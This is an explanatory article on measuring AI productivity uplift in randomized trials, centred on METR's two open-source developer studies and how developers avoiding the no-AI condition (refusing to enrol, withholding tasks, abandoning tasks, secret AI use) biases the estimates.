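# Estimating AI productivity uplift when participants avoid working without AI

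## What is AI uplift, and why measure it against work without AI?

AI uplift is the factor by which AI assistance increases how much a person gets done. If a programmer finishes a job in half the time with AI, the uplift in time is 2×. If AI slows the programmer down, the uplift is below 1×. Researchers usually estimate uplift with a randomized controlled trial, in which they randomly choose which people or tasks get AI and then compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls such a study an AI evaluation RCT and defines it as a randomized trial of how access to AI, or use of it, affects an outcome. Unlike benchmarks, which score a model's answers on a fixed test, these trials measure the people who use the model.

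The word "uplift" has other uses. Kelly and colleagues found that the UK AI Safety Institute used it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do harm, and that OpenAI used it for changes from one model version to the next. The word also suggests improvement, and some trials find none. For that reason, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 people experienced in running such studies, calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer.

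Every trial of this kind needs participants to do some work without AI, and people increasingly dislike working that way. From August 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid developers of open-source (publicly available) code $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on it. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Those tasks never entered the draw, so METR has no measurement of the work on which this developer expected AI to save nine-tenths of the time.

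### Two times for every task

Each task has two possible completion times for a given developer, one with AI and one without. Statisticians call these the task's potential outcomes. The effect of AI on the task is their difference or ratio. But the developer does the task only once, so nobody can observe both times. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

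Doing the task twice does not solve this problem. In Holland's example, flicking a light switch on and off shows what the switch does only because we assume that the first flick leaves the room as it was. A programmer who has fixed a bug by hand already knows the answer when trying again with AI. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) gives these learning effects as the reason the same participants could not do its task both ways.

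Holland's way out is to give up on the single task and estimate an average. Take a developer with four tasks, whose times are invented here for illustration:

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time without ÷ time with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1× |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2× |
| D | 20 | 2 | 10× |
| Average | 6.75 | 1.75 | 3.9× |

AI saves this developer an average of five hours per task. But a developer who could choose would probably use AI on C and D and do A and B by hand. An observer would then see an average of 2 hours with AI and 1.5 hours without, and might conclude that AI adds half an hour per task. That conclusion would be wrong because the developer used AI for the long tasks.

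Now suppose a random draw picks two of the four tasks for AI, with all six possible pairs equally likely. If A and B get AI, it appears to save 10.5 hours per task; if C and D get it, it appears to add half an hour. Averaged over all six draws, the apparent saving is exactly five hours. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, show that this holds in general: if the potential outcomes are fixed and only the draw is random, the difference between the two groups' averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. This is because the draw doesn't depend on how long a task would take with or without AI, so the tasks done by hand fairly represent how long the others would have taken by hand. A single draw can still give an estimate far from the true average, such as the 10.5 hours above, so trials need many tasks.

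### What has to be true of the people and tasks

The guarantee covers only the tasks in the draw. If the developer holds back task D, the same procedure correctly recovers the average for A, B and C. That average is a saving of 40 minutes per task and a ratio of 1.4×, compared with 3.9× for all four tasks. No one could tell from the data on A, B and C that a task was missing.

The same goes for people. Participants have to consent, and Athey and Imbens point out that those who agree may not resemble those who refuse. A trial's result is therefore an average over a stated population, and its meaning depends on that population. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which covered 246 tasks by 16 developers on mature projects to which they had contributed for five years on average.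 The researchers asked for tasks of no more than two hours, or for longer ones split into pieces. An average over that population might be a poor guide to a novice starting a new project. An average can also be a poor guide within its own population. In the table above, the average saving is five hours, but none of the four tasks saves close to that.

Under Holland's model, random assignment also requires that each unit could have received either treatment. A developer who would abandon a task rather than do it by hand has no completion time without AI to estimate. The tasks must also be defined before they are assigned. Becker and colleagues defined them first because AI can otherwise change what counts as a task, for instance when a developer splits one piece of work into several smaller ones and appears to get more done.

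Finally, the condition of one task must not affect how long another takes. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption, and AI agents make it harder to satisfy. Some of METR's developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

### Randomizing tasks or randomizing people

METR randomized tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI, whereas the older and simpler design randomizes people. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 professional programmers and asked them all to write the same small web server in JavaScript, one group with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the other without. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex task and estimated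 that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

Programmers differ a great deal in speed, which makes the effect of AI harder to measure when each person supplies one measurement in one condition. Randomizing tasks lets researchers compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it, and 16 people can yield 246 measurements. But developers who choose their own tasks know they may have to do any task they submit without AI, which gives them a reason to hold some back. Randomizing people removes some of that reason, but half the participants have to give up AI for the whole trial. METR expects that this would deter more developers from joining and make effects harder to detect.

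Interference also matters to the choice, because if classmates or colleagues share what they learn from AI, a trial may have to assign whole classrooms or teams together. Participants who are not allowed to use AI may also open a chatbot anyway. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group probably cannot get the drug.

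### "Without AI" as a reference point

An effect is always relative to some alternative, as Holland stresses, and working without AI is an alternative that doesn't change each time a company releases a new model. A trial of this year's tool against last year's could show a small gain even if both tools tripled a person's speed. Comparing a person's output before and after they adopt AI mixes the tool's effect with everything else that changed in the meantime. Asking people how much faster they have become is easy, but their answers can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had raised it by 19%.

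Studies define "without AI" differently. Becker and colleagues banned generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but let developers keep using search engines, some of which use AI internally. Other studies allow the comparison group only basic internet search, and some give it access to human experts. Two trials of the same AI tool can therefore correctly report different uplifts if their rules for the comparison group differ.

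### The effect of assignment

Each task is randomly assigned to a condition, but the developer may not follow the assignment. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, define the intention-to-treat effect as the effect of assigning everyone to one group rather than the other, whatever treatment they then take. Researchers estimate it by comparing the groups as randomly assigned, which needs essentially no further assumptions if no outcomes are missing. But if a developer never finishes a no-AI task, an outcome is missing, because the task has no completion time to compare.

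The intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to a treatment, shrinks towards zero when participants ignore their assignment. People often call it "biased towards the null" for this reason. Hernán and colleagues disagree, because it still correctly measures the effect of assignment. People who call it biased have in mind the per-protocol effect, which is what the trial would have found had everyone followed the rules. Researchers cannot get the per-protocol effect by dropping the rule-breakers from the data, since the people who comply may differ from those who do not.

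In METR's first trial, developers could choose not to use AI on AI-allowed tasks, and in 16.4% of the recordings that the researchers checked, they prompted no model. Using AI on a no-AI task broke the rules, and the researchers found three instances of this in 54 recordings. The trial's +19% is therefore the effect of allowing AI, including the times when developers saw no use for it. That may be the number an employer needs when deciding whether to buy licences, but it doesn't measure what AI does for the people who rely on it.

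Participants also know which condition they are in. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) warns that the effect of assignment then includes any change in behaviour that the assignment itself causes. For example, some of METR's developers reported that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

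### Reading the numbers

Becker and colleagues report the percentage change in completion time, which is negative when AI makes work faster. The speed factor is the time without AI divided by the time with it, or 1 ÷ (1 + change in time).

| Change in time | Speed factor | Logarithm of the time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| +100% | 0.5× | +0.69 |
| +19% | 0.84× | +0.17 |
| −18% | 1.22× | −0.20 |
| −50% | 2× | −0.69 |
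| −90% | 10× | −2.30 |

The +19% comes from METR's first trial, and the −18% from the developers who returned for its second. Percentage changes in time get closer together as tools improve, so −90% and −95% look similar even though they are speed factors of 10× and 20×. The term "50% speedup" is also ambiguous, since it could mean half the time (2×) or 50% more speed (1.5×). Becker and colleagues concede that their use of "speedup" for a change in time is a mild abuse of language.

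Anyone reporting an uplift figure also needs to say what it measures. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3× as fast with AI, while the median reported gain in the value of the work was 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question. Another note by METR (2026) separates time saved on the tasks people did before AI, time saved on the tasks they choose now, and the gain in value.

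The table's last column shows why trials analyse the logarithm of time. Suppose AI doubles the time on one task and halves it on another. The average change in time is +25%, which suggests a slowdown, but the average speed factor is 1.25×, which suggests a speedup. The changes in log time average to zero. On a log scale, halving a one-hour task also counts the same as halving a ten-hour task, which suits a proportional effect. The log scale also keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the results.

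Becker and colleagues fit this equation to their data:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer may use AI on the task and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's estimate, made before random assignment, of how long the task would take without AI. The coefficient β is the effect of allowing AI on the logarithm of completion time, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage change. Including the forecast adjusts for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups. The AI-allowed tasks were a little harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. By the plain ratio of average times, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed (a speedup of 0.75×), and adjusting for the forecasts reduces this to 19%.

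A logarithmic average can misstate the change in total hours, especially when AI helps most on the longest tasks. In the four-task example, it gives a speed factor of 2.1×, which describes a typical task, but total hours over a working month fall by a factor of 3.9×. Becker and colleagues convert β into a change in average time by assuming that the scatter in the error term is the same with and without AI, which doesn't hold when there are tasks like D.

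### Who uses the estimates

Employers want to know whether a tool is worth its price, and some, like Google, run trials on their own staff. Economists study which workers benefit, and Becker and colleagues note that earlier work tends to find larger benefits for less experienced workers. Governments and AI companies use uplift studies to judge whether a model would help someone attempt a biological attack, for example, and Paskov and colleagues describe how the results inform decisions about deployment.

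Others want to know whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR calls the effect of AI tools on developers' productivity an important input to that question and plans to keep measuring it. Some existing estimates use no comparison group. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone give the company's individual researchers an uplift above 2×.

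## What happened when METR's developers would not work without AI?

METR ran two randomized trials of AI assistance with open-source developers, one from February to June 2025 and another that began in August 2025. Both required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI. As far as METR knows, nobody objected to this during recruitment for the first trial. In the second, so many developers refused to join or withheld tasks from randomization that METR no longer trusts that trial's result.

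METR (2026) gives these figures for the two trials:

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%)<br>New: −4% (−15% to +9%) |
| Speed factor | 0.84× (0.72× to 0.98×) | Returning: 1.22× (0.92× to 1.61×)<br>New: 1.04× (0.92× to 1.18×) |

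The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. They account for chance, but not for developers who did not take part or tasks that were never randomized.

### The first trial

To find developers who knew their projects well, Becker and colleagues contacted recent contributors to popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code. They also recruited through professional contacts and Reddit. Fifty-one developers filled in a form to express interest, and the researchers chose about 20. Several dropped out early for reasons unrelated to the trial, which left 16. Their projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code.

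Before the random assignment, each developer forecast how long every task on their list would take with and without AI. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long they had spent. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The result therefore applies to the tools of early 2025.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24% (a speed factor of 1.32×). Economics experts predicted an average cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20% (1.25×).

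These forecasts were wrong on average, but they helped predict where AI would be more useful. AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, of a third or more. The smaller the saving they forecast, the more AI slowed them. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons between such small groups of tasks. The pattern still matters for the second trial, because the tasks that developers later withheld were ones where they expected AI to help a lot.

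The first trial also gave an early sign that developers might avoid working without AI. In a revised version of their paper, Becker and colleagues added a possible source of bias: developers who rely heavily on AI might be less willing to sign up. After the trial, one developer said they would probably not take part again because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.

The developers had committed to finishing every task, but after random assignment they abandoned similar numbers of tasks in the two conditions. Three developers left a total of seven no-AI tasks unfinished, and four left a total of six AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Among developers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown with AI allowed was 21%, close to the main result.

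Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because a task turned out to be too hard. This could have biased the results, because a task that is too hard by hand may be manageable with AI. The developers said they did not drop the tasks because of the rule on AI use, and the researchers reviewed the dropped tasks and found no sign that they had.

The researchers had less information about the tasks that developers never listed, because nobody recorded them. Participants described the tasks they did list as "completely standard" for their projects, though smaller than usual.

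### The second trial

METR started a new study in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing as the tools improved. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer gives an agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, tests it and revises it before reporting back.

Ten developers from the first trial returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer or less mature. The 57 developers had a median of ten years of experience and worked on 143 repositories (codebases).

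For the returning developers, the estimate moved from a slowdown to a speedup of 1.22×. The data fit a wide range of effects, though, and the interval for these developers overlaps with the first trial's at slowdowns of 2% to 9%. The comparison also does not cleanly show how the same people did before and after the tools improved, because six of the original 16 did not take part again. If the keenest AI users were among those six, the ten who returned do not represent the whole group well.

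The estimate for the new developers is harder to explain. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI helped less in large, old codebases that the developers knew well, and they thought it might help substantially in small, new projects. By that reasoning, the new recruits should have gained more than the returning developers, but their estimated speedup was only 1.04×. The two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect which developers and tasks were missing from each group.

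### How developers avoided the no-AI condition

Some developers never joined the second trial. METR reports that recruiting and retaining participants became harder, and that a growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI. This creates enrolment selection, which is bias from who agrees to take part. One developer from the first trial replied "I'm torn" when invited to the second, because they wanted to help update the evidence but also really liked using AI. METR does not say how many developers refused because they did not want to work without AI.

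Other developers joined but did not submit some tasks because the draw might assign those tasks to the no-AI condition, a practice called task withholding. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR in surveys that they had done this. This is a share of developers, so it can't be used to work out how many tasks are missing. METR thinks the missing tasks are a minority.

The developer quoted earlier, who avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, was concerned about time. Another complained about the experience of working without AI, saying that doing too much "the old fashioned way" was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

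Developers may dislike working without AI even if it doesn't save them much time. In the first trial, AI slowed the developers down on average, but 69% of them kept using Cursor afterwards, and some said that working with AI took less effort. A developer might withhold a task because AI would make it ten times as fast or because doing it by hand would be tedious, and METR's survey figure covers both reasons.

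The third way to avoid working without AI was to submit a task, see it assigned to the no-AI condition and then not finish it. This causes attrition, the loss of outcomes after assignment. METR reports that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of their no-AI tasks, so METR can't compare that developer's work with and without AI.

Attrition differs from the other two problems because METR knows which tasks were randomized. The researchers have at least a description of each unfinished task and the condition it was assigned to, but they learn of a withheld task only if the developer mentions it in a survey.

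### Why the pay cut makes the cause unclear

Between the two trials, METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and AI tools improved. Either change could have made developers less willing to work without AI.

An example shows how similar the two effects can be. Suppose a developer plans to do two tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI would halve the time. Outside the trial, the developer uses AI for both and works for four hours. In the trial, on average one of the two tasks will be in the no-AI condition, so the developer expects to work for six hours. At $150 an hour, they earn $900. But they would have worked four hours anyway, so the trial in effect pays them $450 for each of the two extra hours.

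The next table repeats this calculation for the lower pay rate and for a better AI tool. All the numbers except the two pay rates are invented.

| Pay for each extra hour of work | At $150 an hour | At $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes both tasks 2× as fast | $450 | $150 |
| AI makes both tasks 10× as fast | $183 | $61 |

A developer who wants at least $200 for each extra hour would join only in the top-left case. Either the pay cut or the better tool alone would deter this developer. METR changed both at once, a move from the top left of the table to the bottom right. It did not offer the old rate to developers with the new tools, so enrolment figures can't show how much each change mattered.

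Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason avoidance increased, and that the lower pay probably contributed. The case of the developer who did not want to return after the first trial supports this view, since that developer was paid $150 an hour and still objected to working without AI. But interviews cannot fully separate the two causes, because a developer who says that giving up AI isn't worth it may mean that it isn't worth it for $50 an hour.

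The original rate of $150 wasn't especially generous for people this experienced. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a podcast interview with one of the researchers, McKenzie comments that it was not necessarily competitive, though closer to the market rate than he would expect from most research organisations. But METR was paying people for work they already wanted to do on their own projects. For some, the money may have been a bonus, and a smaller bonus may not have been enough to make up for losing AI.

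### Other problems with the measurements

METR found several other problems, which it considered less serious than the missing developers and tasks. Time measurement may be the hardest to fix, because developers can do other work while an agent runs.

Take two tasks that would each need two hours by hand. A developer gives each to an agent, and both agents finish within the same hour. During that hour the developer spends 15 minutes on each task and has the other half hour free. Depending on what the developer records, the same work gives three different speed factors:

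| What the developer records | Total for both tasks | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| One hour for each task | 2 hours | 2× |
| The hour that passed, counted once | 1 hour | 4× |
| Only the minutes of attention | 30 minutes | 8× |

This was a smaller problem in the first trial. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers who were allowed to use AI spent only about 4% of their time waiting for it. They had also been told to count only active time. When the researchers estimated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings, they got 25%, compared with 24% from the times developers reported for the same tasks. For the second trial, METR calls the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Running tasks side by side is one way agents could save these developers time, and banning AI on half of the tasks may have left them with fewer tasks to run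 that way.

A second fault is that the quality of the work can differ between conditions. If AI leads someone to write more tests, the task takes longer than it needs to, but the result may be better. Becker and colleagues looked for this in the first trial. Developers wrote 47% more code relative to each task's forecast length when AI was allowed, but the difference could plausibly have been chance. More code isn't necessarily better, and the researchers saw no clear difference in the quality of the finished work.

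Agents also changed which tasks people attempted. Some developers told METR they had begun to choose work that suited AI's strengths, so their tasks in the trial might differ from those of developers outside it. The time saved could also be misleading. If a developer uses AI to build a minor feature in an hour, and it would have taken ten hours by hand, the trial would record a saving of nine hours. But without AI the developer might never have built the feature, and it might not be worth ten hours of work.

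### What METR concluded

In its February 2026 announcement, METR calls the new data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect on productivity. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more. It also thinks the estimates are probably too low, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones people expected AI to help most.

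METR's *Progress Report* (2026) puts the finding more strongly, saying that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, though it also calls the trial method "now unreliable". The intervals alone don't establish an acceleration, since both include no effect. METR's conclusion therefore also relies on its judgment about what is missing from the data and on its conversations with participants. Those conversations deserve some caution, because the developers in the first trial had also told METR that AI was making them faster. METR notes that such reports can be quite unreliable.

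In response, METR listed six lines of research. Three keep random assignment:

- It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the rules.
- It could set the tasks itself, as earlier trials did, and have developers do them either with or without AI.
- It could randomize developers instead of tasks.

The other three don't require anyone to give up AI. METR could study records of how people use it, such as session transcripts or the share of GitHub commits (saved code changes) that Claude Code had written, which was roughly 4%. It could survey developers about their productivity with more carefully chosen questions and combine the answers with studies of how they spend their time. It could also keep testing how well agents complete tasks on their own.

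### Do control groups erode in other trials?

Other researchers also struggle to maintain a group that works without AI, but the problem is usually different. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025, around the time METR's second trial began. The experts discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials comparing people who had access to a language model with people who did not. Biology was the most common subject, and the median study had 110 participants.

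Paskov and colleagues list nine challenges that came up in the interviews, and refusal to work without AI isn't one of them. The experts had trouble recruiting for other reasons. For example, a researcher cannot recruit real terrorists to test whether AI would help them, and one expert studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

The experts worried more about contamination, which happens when people in the comparison group use AI despite the rules. Avoidance removes an observation from the trial when a developer withholds a task, but a task done secretly with a chatbot stays in the data even though it no longer shows how long the work takes without AI.

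The experts suggested several ways to prevent or detect this. Researchers can lend participants laptops with restricted access, block AI websites on the network, or keep the two groups apart. They can also monitor participants, or let them admit after the study to using AI without penalty. Paskov and colleagues point out that paying participants for good performance may make them try as hard as they would in real life, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

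These experts reported cheating, whereas METR's developers stayed away, and one likely reason is that researchers often set the tasks themselves. Someone who spends an afternoon on an exercise loses little by doing it without AI. METR's developers were working on their own projects, could choose which tasks to submit, and had to live with the delay if a task was randomly assigned to be done without AI. The date of the interviews may matter too, since METR saw avoidance increase as agents spread through 2025. Only one of the 16 experts worked at an AI company, so the interviews also provide little evidence about trials inside the companies whose staff may depend on AI most.

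The experts also described a slower change in the meaning of "without AI". One observed that a comparison group always has some technology, and that people stop calling a tool AI once they are used to it. For instance, programmers had autocomplete before Copilot. When McKenzie interviewed Joel Becker about the first METR trial, Becker explained the no-AI condition as "development in 2019". The actual rules were looser, since they allowed search engines that use some AI.

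Participants also change over time. Another expert told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a study with the same participants six months later would give a different result, because they would have become more familiar with language models. Becker and colleagues raised the concern about their own trial that developers who work with AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. AI would then appear to save more time even if developers were no faster with it than before.

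## Which way does avoidance bias the estimate?

When developers avoid working without AI, a trial will probably make AI look less useful than it is, though this depends on which work they avoid and when. If they refuse to join or withhold tasks, they do so before tasks are randomly assigned, which changes the work the trial covers. Leaving no-AI tasks unfinished or secretly using AI on them happens after assignment, so it can also distort the comparison between AI and no-AI tasks.

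| How developers avoid the no-AI condition | When | What is lost | Is the comparison fair for what remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not enrol | Before assignment | All of their tasks | Yes |
| They do not submit a task | Before assignment | That task, in both conditions | Yes |
| They do not finish a no-AI task | After assignment | That task's completion time | Often not |
| They secretly use AI on a no-AI task | After assignment | The time the task would have taken by hand | Yes for the effect of assignment, but not for the effect of using AI |

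### Developers who never join

A developer who refuses to join takes all of their tasks out of the trial, including those that AI would not have sped up. The result is still a fair estimate for the people who joined, but perhaps not for anyone else. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2019) uses the term "external validity bias" for the gap between the average effect in a trial and the average effect in the population of interest.

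Andrews and Oster use the example of a trial of working from home at a Chinese call centre. About half of the workers volunteered, and the trial randomized among those who were eligible. The volunteers had longer commutes than the workforce as a whole (112 minutes against 97), and more of them had children. Such differences matter only if they also predict how much a person gains from working from home. When Andrews and Oster adjusted for the measured differences, the estimated gain in job performance rose slightly, from 0.271 to 0.289.

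At the call centre, volunteering gave workers a chance to work from home, so those who expected to benefit from that had a reason to join. Developers already have AI, and joining METR's trial meant giving it up on about half of their tasks, which gives those who expect to benefit from AI a reason to refuse. In the recruitment notice for its first trial, which Becker and colleagues reproduce, METR told prospective participants that AI would be off limits for one set of tasks, but that it did not expect this to be a large impediment.

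Economists call this randomization bias, because random assignment itself changes who takes part. Heckman and Smith discuss it in *Assessing the Case for Social Experiments* (1995), which covers trials of social programmes such as job training. In METR's case, the developers who refused were avoiding a rule that existed only because METR needed a comparison group. They had not given up open-source work or AI tools.

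Organisations can select themselves in a similar way. Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, considers a researcher who needs a site willing to test a risky treatment, where each site decides based on its own forecast of the effect. Ahlin shows that this can bias both a randomized trial and an ordinary observational comparison. Observing who uses AI instead of assigning it at random therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because developers' forecasts also influence who uses AI and on which tasks.

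Someone who quits partway through a trial may cause a different kind of loss. Becker and colleagues usually randomized several of a developer's tasks at a time. A developer who quits between batches removes only tasks that haven't been randomized yet, as if they had never enrolled for them. One who quits mid-batch leaves tasks that have been assigned to a condition but have no completion time.

### Tasks that developers withhold

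Withholding a task works like refusing to enrol, but on a smaller scale. The comparison is fair for the submitted tasks, and the average covers only those tasks. A short formula gives the difference between that average and the average for all tasks.

For each task, let S be 1 if the developer submits it and 0 if not, and let D be the number of hours that AI would save. Let P be the share of tasks that developers submit, which is also the average of S. The covariance of S and D, which measures whether they tend to rise together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

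Cov(S, D) = mean(S × D) − P × mean(D)

The product S × D equals D for a submitted task and zero for a withheld one. Its average over all tasks is therefore P × mean(D among submitted tasks), and substituting this gives:

Cov(S, D) = P × [mean(D among submitted tasks) − mean(D)]

Dividing both sides by P gives the bias:

mean(D among submitted tasks) − mean(D) = Cov(S, D) ÷ P

Andrews and Oster use a version of this result for people with different chances of joining a trial, and credit it to earlier work by Olsen and colleagues. If developers tend to withhold the tasks on which AI would save the most time, the covariance is negative and the trial underestimates the average saving. It overestimates the saving if they tend to withhold tasks on which AI would save little. If their choices are unrelated to the saving, there is no bias on average, however many tasks are missing.

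Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 9 hours and the other four to 2 hours. The table shows the result a trial would give, ignoring chance variation, if the developer withheld some of the four tasks that AI speeds up most.

| Tasks withheld | Average saving | Bias, Cov(S, D) ÷ P | Total hours without and with AI | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
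| None | 3.8 hours | 0 | 100 and 62 | 1.61× |
| Two of the four | 2.75 hours | −0.84 ÷ 0.8 = −1.05 hours | 80 and 58 | 1.38× |
| All four | 1 hour | −1.68 ÷ 0.6 = −2.8 hours | 60 and 54 | 1.11× |

Selection can bias the estimate heavily even if it affects only a minority of tasks. In this example, the four withheld tasks are a minority, but they account for 32 of the 38 hours that AI would save. Without them, a developer who could finish the whole list 1.61× as fast appears to gain almost nothing. METR argues that the bias in its second trial is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but this is only partly reassuring.

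*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) lists three things that together produce this kind of bias: the chance of inclusion varies, the effect varies, and the two are correlated. They appear separately if the formula is written out as:

bias = correlation of S and D × standard deviation of D × √((1 − P) ÷ P)

A few missing tasks matter so much because the savings vary widely from task to task. The standard deviation is 3.4 hours, nearly as large as the average saving of 3.8 hours. If AI saved about the same time on every task, developers could withhold many tasks without changing the result much.

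METR can't use the formula to correct its own estimate, because it doesn't know how much time AI would have saved on the withheld tasks. It also doesn't know the saving on any single submitted task, because developers did each task only once. Heckman and Smith point out that an experiment cannot show how gains vary across people without further assumptions, and the same is true of tasks.

### The choice of average

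The speed factors in the table compare total hours. Averaging the logarithms of the times, as METR's regression does, gives different answers:

| Tasks withheld | Speed factor from total hours | Speed factor from average log times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61× | 2.03× |
| Two of the four | 1.38× | 1.62× |
| All four | 1.11× | 1.11× |

The log average is higher for the full list because it gives every task's speed factor the same weight, and AI makes four of the ten tasks five times as fast. Total hours depend more on the six tasks that AI barely helps with, since they take up 54 of the 62 hours that remain.

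Comparing different kinds of average can hide the bias. With two tasks withheld, the log average is 1.62×, almost the same as the 1.61× calculated from total hours for the full list. Someone who compared those two numbers might conclude that withholding tasks hadn't biased the estimate, although it lowered both kinds of average.

### Tasks that developers leave unfinished

A task that a developer withholds from the study is missing from both conditions. But when a developer abandons a task because they have to do it without AI, similar tasks remain in the AI-allowed condition, so the two conditions no longer contain the same mix of work.

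Suppose half of a trial's tasks take 4 hours by hand and 3 hours with AI, and the other half take 20 hours by hand and 10 hours with AI. If developers finish everything, tasks take 12 hours on average without AI and 6.5 hours with it, a speed factor of 1.85×. If developers abandon half of the long no-AI tasks, the average without AI falls to 9.3 hours and the speed factor to 1.44×. If they abandon all of the long no-AI tasks, the average without AI falls to 4 hours and the speed factor to 0.62×, so AI appears to slow developers down even though it speeds up every task.

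If AI saves time on every task, it also saves time on average for whichever tasks developers submit, so withholding tasks could not produce a measured slowdown. Becker and colleagues recognized that if developers in their trial finished only the easy no-AI tasks, the AI-allowed tasks would be harder on average, which could contribute to a slowdown. They therefore asked developers to commit to finishing all their tasks.

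The size of this bias depends on how long the missing tasks would take without AI. In the ten-task example, every task takes 10 hours without AI. If the developer abandoned the four tasks that AI helps with most whenever they were assigned to the no-AI condition, the remaining no-AI tasks would still average 10 hours, and the speed factor would remain 1.61×. The bias could also go the other way if developers skip short no-AI chores because they aren't worth the effort. The remaining no-AI tasks would then be longer than average, making AI look better than it is. Long tasks seem more likely to go missing, since they take more effort and developers may run out of time to finish them.

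Adjusting for each task's forecast length can account for missing tasks that developers expected to be long, but not for tasks that looked short, dragged on and became too frustrating to finish. When developers abandon tasks like these, the no-AI tasks that remain are the ones that went unusually well.

The developer in METR's second trial who finished none of their no-AI tasks poses a different problem, because their AI-allowed tasks may still be in the data. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues generally did not add developer fixed effects, which would have limited the comparison to tasks done by the same person. TFD (2026) infers in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that METR used the same kind of regression for the second trial. If so, including this developer's tasks would make AI look better if they work unusually fast, and worse if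 they work slowly.

The first trial showed little sign that unfinished tasks caused its slowdown. Among developers who finished all their no-AI tasks, tasks took 42% longer with AI allowed (0.70×), compared with 19% overall. If unfinished no-AI tasks had created the slowdown, it should have been smaller among these developers. The group was small, though, so its larger slowdown may be due to chance.

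Other trials have avoided uneven dropout. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), adults in Argentina answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers randomized 1,795 people, and 64% of the AI group and 66% of the other group finished. The exercise took about 20 minutes, so doing it without AI was only a small burden. Similar completion rates don't prove that similar people finished in both groups, but the researchers also found that those who finished had similar backgrounds. When the rates differ, researchers can use them to calculate trimming bounds, which are limits on how large or small the effect could be.

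### Secret use of AI

Secret use of AI on no-AI tasks leaves the randomly assigned groups comparable, but it usually makes the difference between them smaller.

In the ten-task example, suppose the developer submits every task but secretly uses AI on one of the four tasks AI speeds up most, whenever that task is in the no-AI condition. The average no-AI time falls from 10 hours to 9.2, and the speed factor falls from 1.61× to 1.48×. If the developer does this on all four tasks, the speed factor falls to 1.10×, almost the same as the 1.11× from withholding them, even though no data are missing.

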